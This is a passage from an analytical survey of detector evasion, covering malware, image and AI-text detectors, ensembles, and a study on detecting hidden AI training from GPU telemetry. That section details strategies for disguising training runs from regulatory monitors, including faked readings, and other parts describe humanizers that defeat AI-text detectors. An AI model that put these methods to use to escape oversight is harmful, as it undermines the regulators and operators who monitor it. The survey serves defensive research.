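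The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the inequality above, and the usual measure for a sticker placed on an object, for example, does not. The theorem covers altered inputs of every class, whereas evaders of a spam filter alter only spam, so flagging a suspicious message is already the right answer and nobody has to recover its label. We can therefore infer much less from the theorem about what such a filter can achieve. The theorem also concerns only the worst case, so a detector could still catch most of the attacks people actually use.

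### Unseen image generators

Detectors of AI-generated images face a different kind of novelty, because new generators keep appearing. *UniGADD* (Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov, 2026) combined examples of known fakes with a closer model of real images. Its detector takes features from an existing image network, sorts real images into clusters, and then trains in two stages. The first stage pulls together images from the same real cluster or the same generator, and pushes the groups apart. The second stage uses only real images, tightening each cluster and pushing its outliers away from the centre, in the hope that fakes from new generators will fall outside the clusters.

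UniGADD calls an image fake if it is closer to the centre of a known generator's images than to any cluster of real ones, so its final decision isn't quite anomaly detection. A new kind of fake that is far from all of these centres and clusters still passes if the nearest one is a real cluster.

Tomczyk and colleagues used 16 generators and withheld between 3 and 13 of them from training. The table gives accuracy averaged over real and fake images, so guessing would score 50%.

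| Generators withheld | Accuracy on generators in training | Accuracy on withheld generators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.2% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 87.4% |
| 7 | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| 9 | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| 11 | 90.9% | 84.6% |
| 13 | 91.0% | 71.0% |

With 13 generators withheld, the best rival to UniGADD reached 67.7%. With only 3 withheld, an earlier detector reached 86.8%, slightly better than UniGADD. This suggests that the extra work on real images helps most when examples of fakes are scarce.

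Other results in the same paper make these figures hard to trust. The appendix reports tests that vary one setting at a time. With the number of clusters used in the main experiments, accuracy on unseen generators was only 54.0%. In another test, the two parts of the second training stage gave 71.4% and 73.0% when used separately but 61.2% together. The appendix doesn't explain why these results are so far below the main ones.

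Even if the main figures are right, the experiment measures resistance to distribution shift, not evasion, because the images came from an unseen generator and weren't made to get past UniGADD. An evader could edit a generated image until it passed. Tomczyk and colleagues didn't test even simple changes such as blurring or compression, and they list adversarial training as future work.

### When unusual inputs are innocent

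The second assumption fails most clearly in computer networks. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, pointed out that even basic properties of network traffic, such as the amount of data sent and the length of connections, vary enormously over short periods. Large departures from the average are therefore common and usually harmless. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding what is new, because finding what is new would require examples of everything normal.

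Medical data have the same problem. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applied a standard statistical outlier test to genuine readings from intensive-care patients. The test marked about 5% of an average patient's readings as outliers, but 37% for the most unusual patient. An anomaly detector trained on all patients may accept such a wide range of readings that it accepts altered ones too.

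The attacks in this study change a reading on its way from a sensor to a prediction model, for example so that a glucose monitor's data lead to an unnecessary insulin dose. ROAST first simulates attacks on every patient's data and sorts the patients into two groups by how large the effects are. It then trains the anomaly detector on ordinary readings from the less affected group, mixed with altered readings from the same patients to keep the detector from learning too narrow a definition of normal. This hybrid design is meant to catch more attacks, but it loses the main advantage of anomaly detection, which is that it needs no attack examples.

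Compared with training on every patient's ordinary data, ROAST raised the true-positive rate by an average of 16.2% in relative terms for an attack that doesn't use the prediction model's internals, and by 3.9% for FGSM. Adding altered readings from all patients helped less, so the choice of patients also contributed to the gain. The average true-positive rate was 71% when Elnawawy and colleagues chose the patients with one attack and tested the detectors on another, and 73% when they used the same attack for both.

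These gains are less impressive because the comparison did not hold the false-positive rate fixed, and four of the five detectors used a setting that treats half the training data as anomalous. That setting makes sense when half the training readings are altered, but Elnawawy and colleagues kept it for the detectors trained only on ordinary data. Those detectors would then flag roughly half of all ordinary readings, so no hospital could use them. With FGSM, the share of one detector's flags that were correct fell from 60% to 39% under ROAST.

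The largest gain, 89.8%, came from records in which the attacker changed pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats per minute. The highest genuine rate in those records was 130, so a rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every altered reading with no false alarms. This made it an easy test of anomaly detection. Elnawawy and colleagues also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, and they acknowledge that one who did might weaken the attack to lower its anomaly score.

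## Can a detector rely on features an evader cannot change?

An evader can often defeat an anomaly detector by making a malicious input look ordinary, but some changes would stop the attack from working. If every workable strategy leaves the same trace, a detector can look for that trace, and its makers don't have to foresee each strategy.

Write $W(x)$ for the set of all altered versions of a malicious input $x$ that still do what the evader wants. The safest feature $h$ for a detector to use is one with

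$$h(x')=h(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in W(x)$$

A detector that uses only features the evader cannot change gives every version of the attack the same score, including versions nobody has thought of yet. In Dai and colleagues' terms, these features do not vary over the evader's threat set, whatever that set contains.

Few features are impossible for an evader to change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that a detector can also use features the evader can only increase, as long as its score never falls when they rise. They also prove that every robust detector has this form once its features are described in the right way. This result is close to the definition of robustness, since a detector is robust exactly when no workable change gets a flagged program past it.

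Protection is weaker when the evader can hide the trace, but only by making the attack slower, more expensive or less effective.

### Features that the attack needs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for features of malicious PDF files that are *conserved*, meaning that changing one on its own breaks the attack. One detector they studied, SL2013, checks which of 6,087 structural paths a file contains. Each path shows how an object fits into the file. Only 8 of these paths are conserved, such as the one leading to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Hidost, a later version of SL2013, has 7 conserved features out of 961.

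Ordinary training is bad at finding these features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick 8 features for SL2013, only 3 of them were conserved. The features that best separate malicious files from innocent ones often reflect attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy for an evader to change. Conserved features may also be common in innocent files.

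EvadeML is an attack program that adds, deletes and swaps parts of a file and checks that the result still works. A detector that used only the 8 conserved features withstood it on all 100 test files, while the original SL2013 withstood it on 16. But at a false-positive rate of 4%, the 8-feature detector missed 11% of undisguised malicious files, so it would be impractical on its own.

An attacker can also evade a detector that relies on conserved features. Tong and colleagues designed an attack on another detector, PDFRate, that exploited a bug in its feature extractor. The malicious parts remained in the file and still worked, but the extractor no longer recognised them. A version of PDFRate that used only conserved features missed every file. A conserved feature is therefore useful only if the detector can measure it reliably.

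Tong and colleagues got better results by using conserved features to limit adversarial training. The search for damaging alterations could change any feature except the conserved ones, so the detector didn't train on attacks that could never work. The table shows the share of test files on which EvadeML failed.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| No evasion examples | 16% | 2% |
| EvadeML's own output | 96% | 98% |
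| Search that can change any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Search that leaves conserved features alone | 87% | 100% |

Detectors trained on EvadeML's output worked well against EvadeML, but most of them missed every file disguised by MalGAN, an attack that only adds features. The detectors trained with the limited search caught all of those files.

The limited search also produced a version of PDFRate that withstood the feature-extraction attack on 98% of files, even though that attack had defeated the conserved features. The version trained with the unlimited search withstood it on 100%, so much of the resistance to new attacks came from searching widely during training. Conserved features mattered more for SL2013 and Hidost, and they also reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files at low false-positive rates.

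### Scores that added content cannot lower

Malware authors often evade detectors by adding harmless content, because removing parts of a program can break it. A *monotonic classifier* makes such additions useless. If $S$ is the set of features in a program and $o$ is whatever the evader adds, the score $f$ always satisfies

$$f(S\cup o)\;\ge\;f(S)$$

so a program that the detector flags stays flagged however much the evader adds. A linear detector has this property if none of its weights is negative.

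Suppose a detector of malicious phone apps adds 3 points if an app reads text messages and 2 if it hides its icon. The detector subtracts 2 points for a well-known payment library and 2 for a privacy policy. It flags any app that scores above 2. A monotonic version drops the two subtractions.

| App | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware that reads messages and hides its icon | 5 | 5 |
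| The same spyware with a payment library and privacy policy added | 1 | 5 |
| Banking app that reads messages and has a payment library and privacy policy | −1 | 3 |
| Message thief that only reads messages | 3 | 3 |

The monotonic detector catches the padded spyware that the ordinary one misses, but it also flags the banking app, which reads messages to collect login codes. Raising the threshold to 4 would clear the banking app but let the message thief through.

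No other set of non-negative weights would fix this. The banking app has every feature that the message thief has, so a monotonic detector must score the banking app at least as high as the thief. The detector ignores all evidence that an app is benign because an evader could fake it, so it also ignores the real evidence that honest developers supply.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this cost on more than a million programs. Their monotonic detector caught 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an unrestricted detector. (The unrestricted detector therefore caught 71% or 75%, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points.)

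The same idea applies to detectors that watch programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes models in which each new line of a program's activity log can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Harmless-looking activity therefore can't offset what the program has already done.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) compared ordinary and monotonic detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them monthly through 2024. As in McFadden and colleagues' earlier experiment, the attackers inserted code fragments from harmless apps, here up to 100 per app. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps. For the ordinary detectors, it also gives the share of otherwise detected malware that evaded them when the attacker had full access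 to the detector.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Malware that evaded the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

No attack evaded any of the monotonic versions. The inequality above guarantees this for any number of fragments, including fragments that don't exist yet. By contrast, the detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened by adversarial training lost nearly all their protection when the attacker obtained new fragments.

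MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' own design, lost about 20% of its F1 score when made monotonic, while the neural network lost about 65%. The other detectors look only for 10,000 features chosen in advance. MalSets uses a language model to turn each feature's name into numbers, even if the feature first appears after training. A small network then converts each feature into 200 values, and for each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value from any feature in the app. Adding a feature can't lower these maximums, so only the final step, a weighted sum, needs non-negative weights to make the detector monotonic.

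When a detector uses every feature, a harmless app is also less likely to have all the features of a malicious one. Herzog and colleagues report that 32% of malware had all its features matched by a single harmless app when the detector used only the fixed list, compared with 3% when it used every feature. Without an attack, the monotonic MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve published detectors in the comparison, although all the scores were low.

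The guarantee covers only added features, so an attacker could still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious ones, as Microsoft points out in its explanation of these models. Herzog and colleagues do not test removal or concealment, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

### Detecting hidden AI training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, looks for a trace of training that physics makes hard to remove. Several proposals for regulating AI would ban large training runs or require developers to report them. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as *inference* (running a finished model). The evader might be the chips' owner or a customer who rents them from a cloud company.

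The detector uses nine readings that Nvidia's graphics chips report about once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. None of these readings reveals the model or its data. The detector summarises each 30-second window as 166 numbers and passes them to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether the chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 867 training runs, of which 421 were disguised.

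They argue that energy use limits what an evader can hide. Training first runs a model forwards on some data, as inference does, and then runs backwards through it to work out how to adjust it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass on one token (a word or part of a word) uses energy $e$, then for $n$ tokens

$$E_{\text{inference}}\approx ne \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{training}}\approx 3ne$$

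An evader can spread the energy used for training over a longer time or train on less data, but can't train on the same data using only as much energy as inference would.

However, the energy argument compares training and inference on the same number of tokens in the same model, and neither the token count nor the model can be determined from the power readings. A chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens uses as much energy as one that trains, so the detector can't rely on total energy alone. In the version meant for deployment, the stage that separates training from inference uses patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls in power, and doesn't receive absolute power levels. These patterns may be hard to hide, but the energy argument doesn't prove that they are.

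### Results over five rounds

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of evasion strategies in five rounds. In each round, they designed attacks on the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. The fifth round's attacks were *white-box*, meaning the attacker could inspect the detector's internal workings. The table shows how often the detector caught each round's strategies before retraining, and how often it caught a strategy after retraining on only the others from that round and earlier rounds.

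| Round | Class of strategy | Before retraining | After retraining, strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined strategies on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
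| 5 | White-box attacks | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The detector caught 100% of the strategies it had trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari held a family out of training, the detector caught an average of 95.2% across the 18 families that weren't white-box, or 92.2% with the two white-box families included. Some results within these averages were much weaker, with the detector catching 59.1% of training that kept the chip's activity low and 42.6% of white-box attacks that adjusted only a small part of a model.

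The study reports a headline accuracy of 98.2%, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The accuracy figure appears to include disguised runs, because the calculation covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, although the study presents it as a baseline without evasion. It is best read as the accuracy on familiar kinds of work. At this false-positive rate, if only 1% of windows came from training, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

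A real training run can last for weeks, which gives the monitor many windows to check. If the detector flagged 43% of a job's windows, the job would stand out from ordinary work, where it flags 3%. This works only if the false positives are spread fairly evenly across legitimate programs. If most come from a few programs, those programs will look as suspicious as the training run.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

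Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". The results support this when the defender already has examples of similar strategies, but support it less strongly for a new kind of strategy.

The same team designed the attacks and the detector, and retrained the detector after the last attacks. The 100% figures show that the final detector recognised old strategies, but nobody then designed a new attack against it. The results before retraining are a better guide to how it would handle a new attack, and in both the first and the last round the detector caught as little as 6% of some strategies. The attacks used only PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, and no specially written low-level code. No run used more than eight chips, while the training runs that regulators care about use thousands.

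The 20 families cover only six broad techniques, so many of them are related. For example, four families spread work over several chips. The detector from round 3, which had seen none of these four, caught between 71% and 100%. After retraining, it caught at least 99.6% of each held-out family, but it had trained on the other three. Holding out all the strategies that share a technique would have been a stricter test.

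The readings must also be genuine. An owner who controls a chip's software could report false values, much as the attack on PDFRate hid malicious parts from the program looking for them. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need hardware that protects the readings at their source, signs them on their way to the monitor and prevents anyone from replacing the detector. The results depend on these protections, which the study didn't build or test.

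### Making evasion expensive

Even when an evader can hide a feature, doing so may take too much effort. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to malicious PDFs by training detectors that are guaranteed to withstand limited changes to a file's structure, which forces attackers to make larger ones. Keeping the limit small also kept the false-positive rate low.

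Hidden training has a price that the energy argument can estimate. Suppose an evader mixes each token of training with $k$ tokens of inference on the same model. Then

$$\frac{\text{average energy per token}}{\text{energy per token of inference}}\approx\frac{k+3}{k+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{share of energy used for training}\approx\frac{3}{k+3}$$

Raising $k$ from 2 to 20 reduces the average's increase over inference alone from 67% to about 10%, but it also reduces training's share of the energy from 60% to 13%. If the chip's computing rate stays the same, training then takes nearly eight times as long or needs nearly eight times as many chips.

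Rahman and Tajdari say that costs like these make evasion unviable for the largest models. That is plausible for someone who has to run useless inference as camouflage. A company that already serves millions of users needs the inference anyway, so it could mix in training at much lower cost. The study doesn't measure how much its strategies slow training down, and it leaves the cost of white-box evasion to future work. An evader who can wait, or who needs only a small model, might accept a large slowdown.

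Some evasive strategies also use extra power outside the graphics chip, which the chip's own readings don't include. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power with a meter during 49 runs and compared it with the graphics chip's readings. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for four of the evasive strategies, which made the computer's main processor work harder.

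### Ideas instead of wording

AI-written text has no equivalent of the energy needed for training. But tools that disguise it mostly change its wording, so its ideas might be harder to alter. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built on this basis. Some detectors clean up a text before scoring it, but IdeaLens replaces it with an outline. Each item gives a passage's role, such as evaluation, and briefly describes its content.

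Rajendhran and colleagues outlined about a million web documents and trained IdeaLens on 842,000 of the outlines. They had no record of who thought of the ideas, so they used labels from Pangram, the commercial detector described earlier, which predicts who wrote the words. They assumed that the words and ideas in a document usually came from the same source. They reworded the training outlines so that IdeaLens couldn't learn from any original phrasing that remained. For comparison, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents.

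IdeaLens seems to respond to ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues had AI models write documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of documents when the plan gave only the topic, but 6.8% when it gave a full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from full outlines. When 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. The stories IdeaLens missed mostly contained fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of their own.

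Whether this is a strength depends on what the detector is for. Someone who wants to know whether an AI model wrote the words would consider the 6.8% an almost complete failure.

On ordinary documents, where the words and ideas have the same source, ignoring the wording made detection less accurate. IdeaLens, which ignores wording, caught 91.1% of AI documents at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, while ProseLens caught 98.9% at 0.7%. Humanizers and other attacks lowered IdeaLens's detection rate less, by an average of 6.4 percentage points compared with 10.6 for ProseLens. But they lowered Pangram 4's by only 4.9 points, so a detector doesn't have to ignore wording to resist these attacks.

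IdeaLens did particularly poorly on texts rewritten by DIPPER, a paraphrasing tool. It caught 77.6% of them, compared with 97.1% for ProseLens and 95.1% for Pangram 4. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that DIPPER changes the content as well as the style. If so, even automatic rewording can alter the feature that evaders supposedly cannot change.

The qualities that IdeaLens associates with AI ideas include details that could apply to almost anything, claims that go beyond the evidence and a lack of drawbacks. Current AI models tend to produce these qualities, but an AI-written text without them serves an evader just as well. They are therefore more like the missing author's name in a malicious PDF than the script the attack needs.

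The habits may already be changing. IdeaLens caught 97% of stories from older AI models, but only 51% to 79% of stories from four models released after its training data ended. ProseLens also did worse on two of the four. Pangram 4 did not do worse on the newer models, so something in their wording was still a reliable sign of AI writing even though their ideas no longer were.

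## Do ensembles and combined signals make evasion harder?

Evaders can alter most features to some degree, but altering several at once may be harder, which is the reason to combine detectors in an ensemble. How well an ensemble works depends partly on the rule for combining the detectors' outputs, but mostly on whether a single alteration can fool several detectors.

### Ways to combine detectors

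| Rule | The ensemble flags an input if | To get through, an evader has to |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any flags | at least one member flags it | fool every member |
| Majority vote | more than half the members flag it | fool at least half the members |
| Averaging | the mean of the members' scores is above a threshold | lower the mean, perhaps through one member alone |
| Trained combiner | another model, trained on the members' outputs, flags it | fool the members this model relies on |
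| Cheap screen, then costly check | the screen finds it suspicious and the check agrees | fool either stage |
| Disagreement as a warning | the members' verdicts differ too much | fool nearly all the members in the same way |

Averaging members' scores can help the evader because, unlike a majority vote, it takes into account how confident each member is. If two of three members score an input 0.7 and the evader lowers the third's score to 0.05, the mean is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the input passes under averaging, but a majority vote would flag it.

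Running a cheap screen before the full check saves money. If the screen costs a hundredth as much as the full check and passes on 5% of inputs, the two stages together cost about 6% as much as fully checking everything. But an attack that the screen misses never reaches the full check, so the two stages together always miss at least as many attacks as the full check would alone. Operators can reduce the additional misses by setting the screen's threshold low, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some computing time.

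### Shared blind spots

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of evasive inputs and flag 1% of ordinary ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same evasive input with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, and at least two miss it with probability

$$3\times 0.2^2\times 0.8+0.2^3=0.104$$

An ensemble misses 0.8% of evasive inputs if it flags every input that any member flags, and 10.4% if it uses a majority vote. The same calculation gives the share of ordinary inputs that each rule flags.

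The table also covers two cases in which the detectors share blind spots. In the "half shared" column, 10% of evasive inputs evade all three detectors, and each detector independently misses one in nine of the rest, so each still misses 20% overall.

| Rule | Missed, errors independent | Missed, half shared | Missed, all shared | Ordinary inputs flagged, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
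| One detector alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Flag if any flags | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% | 2.97% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Flag only if all flag | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% | 0.0001% |

If all three detectors miss the same inputs, no rule for combining them does better than one detector alone. Even when they share only half their misses, the miss rate for flag-if-any rises from 0.8% to 10.1%.

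Flag-if-any also has nearly three times as many false positives as a single detector. Among 99,000 ordinary inputs, it would flag about 2,940, compared with 30 for a majority vote. To bring its false-positive rate back to 1%, each detector would have to flag only about 0.33% of ordinary inputs, and would then probably miss more than 20% of evasive ones.

Assuming that an ensemble's detectors fail independently is optimistic, because detectors trained on similar data tend to fail on similar inputs. An evader can also deliberately search for a single alteration that fools all of them.

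### Attacking every member at once

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. In one experiment, they combined three published detectors of altered images and flagged an image if any of the three did. One detector examines an image's pixels, another examines the inner layers of the image classifier, and the third measures how unusual the classifier's last hidden layer looks.

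The attackers knew all three detectors. They treated the highest of the three scores as the score of a single detector, and searched for a small alteration that would fool the classifier while keeping this score below the threshold. Fooling the classifier alone took an average alteration of size 0.11 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1). Evading the three detectors as well took 0.18, which is about 60% more but still too small for a person to notice.

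They also made images to fool one detector at a time and checked how often these fooled the others.

| Images made to fool | Also fooled the pixel detector | Also fooled the inner-layer detector | Also fooled the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The last-layer detector added almost nothing to the other two, because images that fooled either of them nearly always fooled it too. He and colleagues suggest that this transfer explains why the combination was weak, but it can only be part of the explanation, since the pixel and inner-layer detectors caught about half of the images made to fool each other. A test that used only those images would have made the pair look useful, but an attacker who targeted all three detectors together still evaded them with a small alteration.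 Low overlap between detectors' mistakes is therefore good evidence that an ensemble makes evasion harder for attackers who don't know about it, but much weaker evidence that it does so for those who do.

### Disagreement as a warning

In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) proposed using disagreement within an ensemble to recognise evasion. They applied this to PDFRate, the random forest described earlier that detects malicious PDF files. When its decision trees were divided, the system returned "uncertain" instead of a verdict. The trees usually agreed on files from a real network, but most evasion attempts, including nine kinds that imitated innocent files, came out as uncertain. Giving each tree a different random selection of features did the most to produce useful disagreement.

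An evader may make some features of a file look innocent while leaving others alone, so the trees that rely on the unchanged features still vote "malicious". But in a random forest, disagreement is just a vote share near one half. Suppose 100 trees vote and the system treats anything between 25 and 75 malicious votes as suspect. It catches the same disguised files as an ordinary detector with its threshold lowered from 50 votes to 25. The rule is still useful if few innocent files fall in that range, but an evader who knows it only has to keep changing the file until fewer than 25 trees vote "malicious".

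He and colleagues tested two image defences against attackers who knew about them. Both defences rely on disagreement between predictions. In the first, called feature squeezing, a classifier labels an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. The defence flags the image if the three predictions differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy on a balanced set of clean and altered images, but the attacks that produced the altered images took no account of the defence.

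He and colleagues, who knew how the defence worked, found successful alterations for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, the alterations had to be 23% larger on average than those needed to beat colour reduction alone. On small photographs, the altered images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so a stricter threshold would probably have flagged more ordinary photographs than altered ones.

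The second defence combines a general digit classifier with specialists that each recognise only some of the digits, and treats low agreement among them as a warning. He et al. altered images so that the general classifier and every relevant specialist gave the same wrong answer. The alterations had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but they were still small. In both experiments, the attacker searched for alterations that also produced agreement, so agreement no longer indicated that an image was genuine.

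### Do more members help, or stronger ones?

He and colleagues may have combined too few defences. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences can't cover every kind of attacker but that a large and varied collection can. It trains each classifier on images transformed in a particular way, and the classifiers can vote on the answer. Adding classifiers gives the attacker more to fool at once. But the attacker can include them all in the search for an adversarial image, and has to fool only half of them if they decide by majority vote.

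Training an ensemble's members to differ doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will be harder to evade. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) rewarded members for disagreeing about the less likely answers, so that an alteration that fooled one would be less likely to fool the others. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to defeat this defence and twelve others.

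In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, the study Rullo cites, Li and Li (2020) instead looked at how strong each ensemble member is. They built Android malware detectors from neural networks, combined the networks' outputs in a weighted sum, and hardened the whole ensemble by using the strongest of several attacks at each step of training. They then tested six detectors, including two hardened ensembles, against 26 attacks.

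Combining networks improved robustness when the individual networks were already robust enough, but had unpredictable effects when they were vulnerable. This fits the worked example. If many alterations fool each member of an ensemble, some of them are likely to fool every member. If only a few alterations fool each member, there may be none that fool them all.

No detector in the study withstood attacks that imitated harmless apps, or attacks that repeatedly applied the best of several methods. The strongest mixture of attack methods also noticeably reduced detection by VirusTotal, which runs files through many commercial antivirus products. Even a large set of separately developed detectors can evidently share weaknesses.

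The hardened detectors were also less accurate on harmless apps. Li and Li wondered whether combining networks would make up for this loss, but when there was no attack, the ensembles did worse on both malicious and harmless apps.

### Choosing the members at random

An ensemble is harder to evade when the attacker doesn't know which of its members will evaluate an input. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* with RESSAP, a system that turns one detector into several smaller ones in four steps.

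1. It ranks the features by how much the original detector relies on them, by how little random noise in them affects its accuracy, and by the sum of these two measures.
2. It forms groups of features of different sizes from the top of these rankings.
3. It adds random noise to the training data and trains one small detector on each group.
4. For each new input, it picks about a third of the small detectors at random and adds up the probabilities they give.

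Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested RESSAP on 600 artificial examples with ten features each. The attacker could submit inputs and see the verdicts but not the detector. It used a standard method that searches along several directions for the decision boundary. The table compares RESSAP with the original detector (a support vector machine) and with versions of RESSAP that lack one component.

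| Detector | Accuracy without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| RESSAP without random choice of members | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Attacks on RESSAP succeeded a third as often as attacks on the original detector, with no loss of accuracy. Most of this improvement remained when the choice of members was fixed, so choosing them at random accounts for only about three percentage points of it. RESSAP also made the attacker submit more inputs in 78% of cases.

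The attack may have made the improvement look larger than it is. Nelson and colleagues designed this search in 2010 for detectors with a convex boundary, which a combination of detectors that use different features may not have. The search may have missed evasions that another attack would have found, and nobody ran an attack designed for RESSAP. The feature groups also overlap heavily. Each group contains the highest-ranked features in its ranking, so groups based on the same ranking all share the top feature, and changing that feature affects every detector that uses those groups.

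Randomness has a further weakness when the evader needs only one success. If a disguised input gets past a third of the possible selections of members, submitting it five times gives it an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The operator could prevent this by always using the same selection for the same input, but the evader could then make a trivial change before each submission. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test RESSAP on real data and compare it with other robust designs.

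### Combining signals of AI-written text

Text detectors can combine many signals, but much of the recent evidence concerns unfamiliar writing rather than deliberate evasion. It still shows whether the combined detectors fail on the same texts. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, compared 14 detectors with several ways of combining them. The table's second column gives accuracy on 32,000 texts of the kind used to fit the combinations, and the third gives accuracy on 1,712 texts from another collection, written partly by different AI models.

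| Method | Familiar collection | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 61.8% (DetectGPT) | 85.9% (Binoculars) |
| Majority vote of all 14 | 60.4% | 79.3% |
| Weighted vote | 59.7% | 73.8% |
| FIBER | 62.0% | 82.7% |

Nearly all of these methods did better on the unfamiliar collection, so scores are best compared within each column. In both columns, the majority vote did worse than the best single detector. Eleven of the 14 detectors need no training examples, and most of those eleven rely on the probability a language model assigns to the words of a text, so their votes depend on much the same evidence.

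The weighted vote used a weight for each detector learned from the familiar texts. It did worse than the plain majority vote on unfamiliar texts, because a detector's reliability depends heavily on the kind of text. One detector had an F1 score of 0.790 on scientific abstracts but 0.140 on restaurant and shop reviews. A trained combiner can therefore overfit its training data, just as a detector tuned to known attacks can.

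FIBER is a more elaborate trained combiner. It models which kinds of text each detector tends to classify correctly, and combines this with the score from one detector, Fast-DetectGPT. On the unfamiliar collection, FIBER had an AUROC of 0.889, while Fast-DetectGPT alone had 0.922, so the extra evidence made the ranking worse. The accuracy comparison is less reliable, because Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose thresholds for detectors with continuous scores, and nobody could have known in advance that Binoculars would do best.

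A combination can do better if it uses each signal only where it helps. *EVIL-Detect for NLPCC 2026 Shared Task 6* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to sort Chinese texts into human-written, AI-written, and human-written but refined by AI. The system's main signal is an estimate of how much an AI model has edited the text. It applies two sets of thresholds to this estimate and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it uses other evidence, chosen according to which two labels are in dispute. A second estimate of editing helps to separate human-written from refined text, and nine votes based on word choice, probability and editing help to identify text written entirely by AI. A few fixed rules then check for leftovers such as web-page code.

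On the final test, the main signal alone had a macro-F1 of 0.841, and the whole system reached 0.889. In an earlier test, the best rule based on probabilities alone had scored 0.633, and the best one based on word frequencies 0.554. The weak signals were therefore useful as tie-breakers, although a plain average would have let them influence the result for every text.

Nearly all the improvement came from separating AI-written from AI-refined text. F1 on AI-written text rose from 0.845 to 0.922, while F1 on human-written text fell from 0.914 to 0.904. Someone who only wants to know whether an AI model was involved would have gained little. The test texts came from unfamiliar subjects and AI models, but nobody had altered them to defeat EVIL-Detect. An evader could delete leftover web-page code.

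Another option is to combine the signals inside one detector. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) adds 30 measurements, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, to the output of a pretrained language model. A small network sets the weight of each measurement for each text. All the detectors were trained on one collection, HC3 Plus, and kept the threshold chosen on it when tested on M4, a collection with other subjects and eight AI models or model families.

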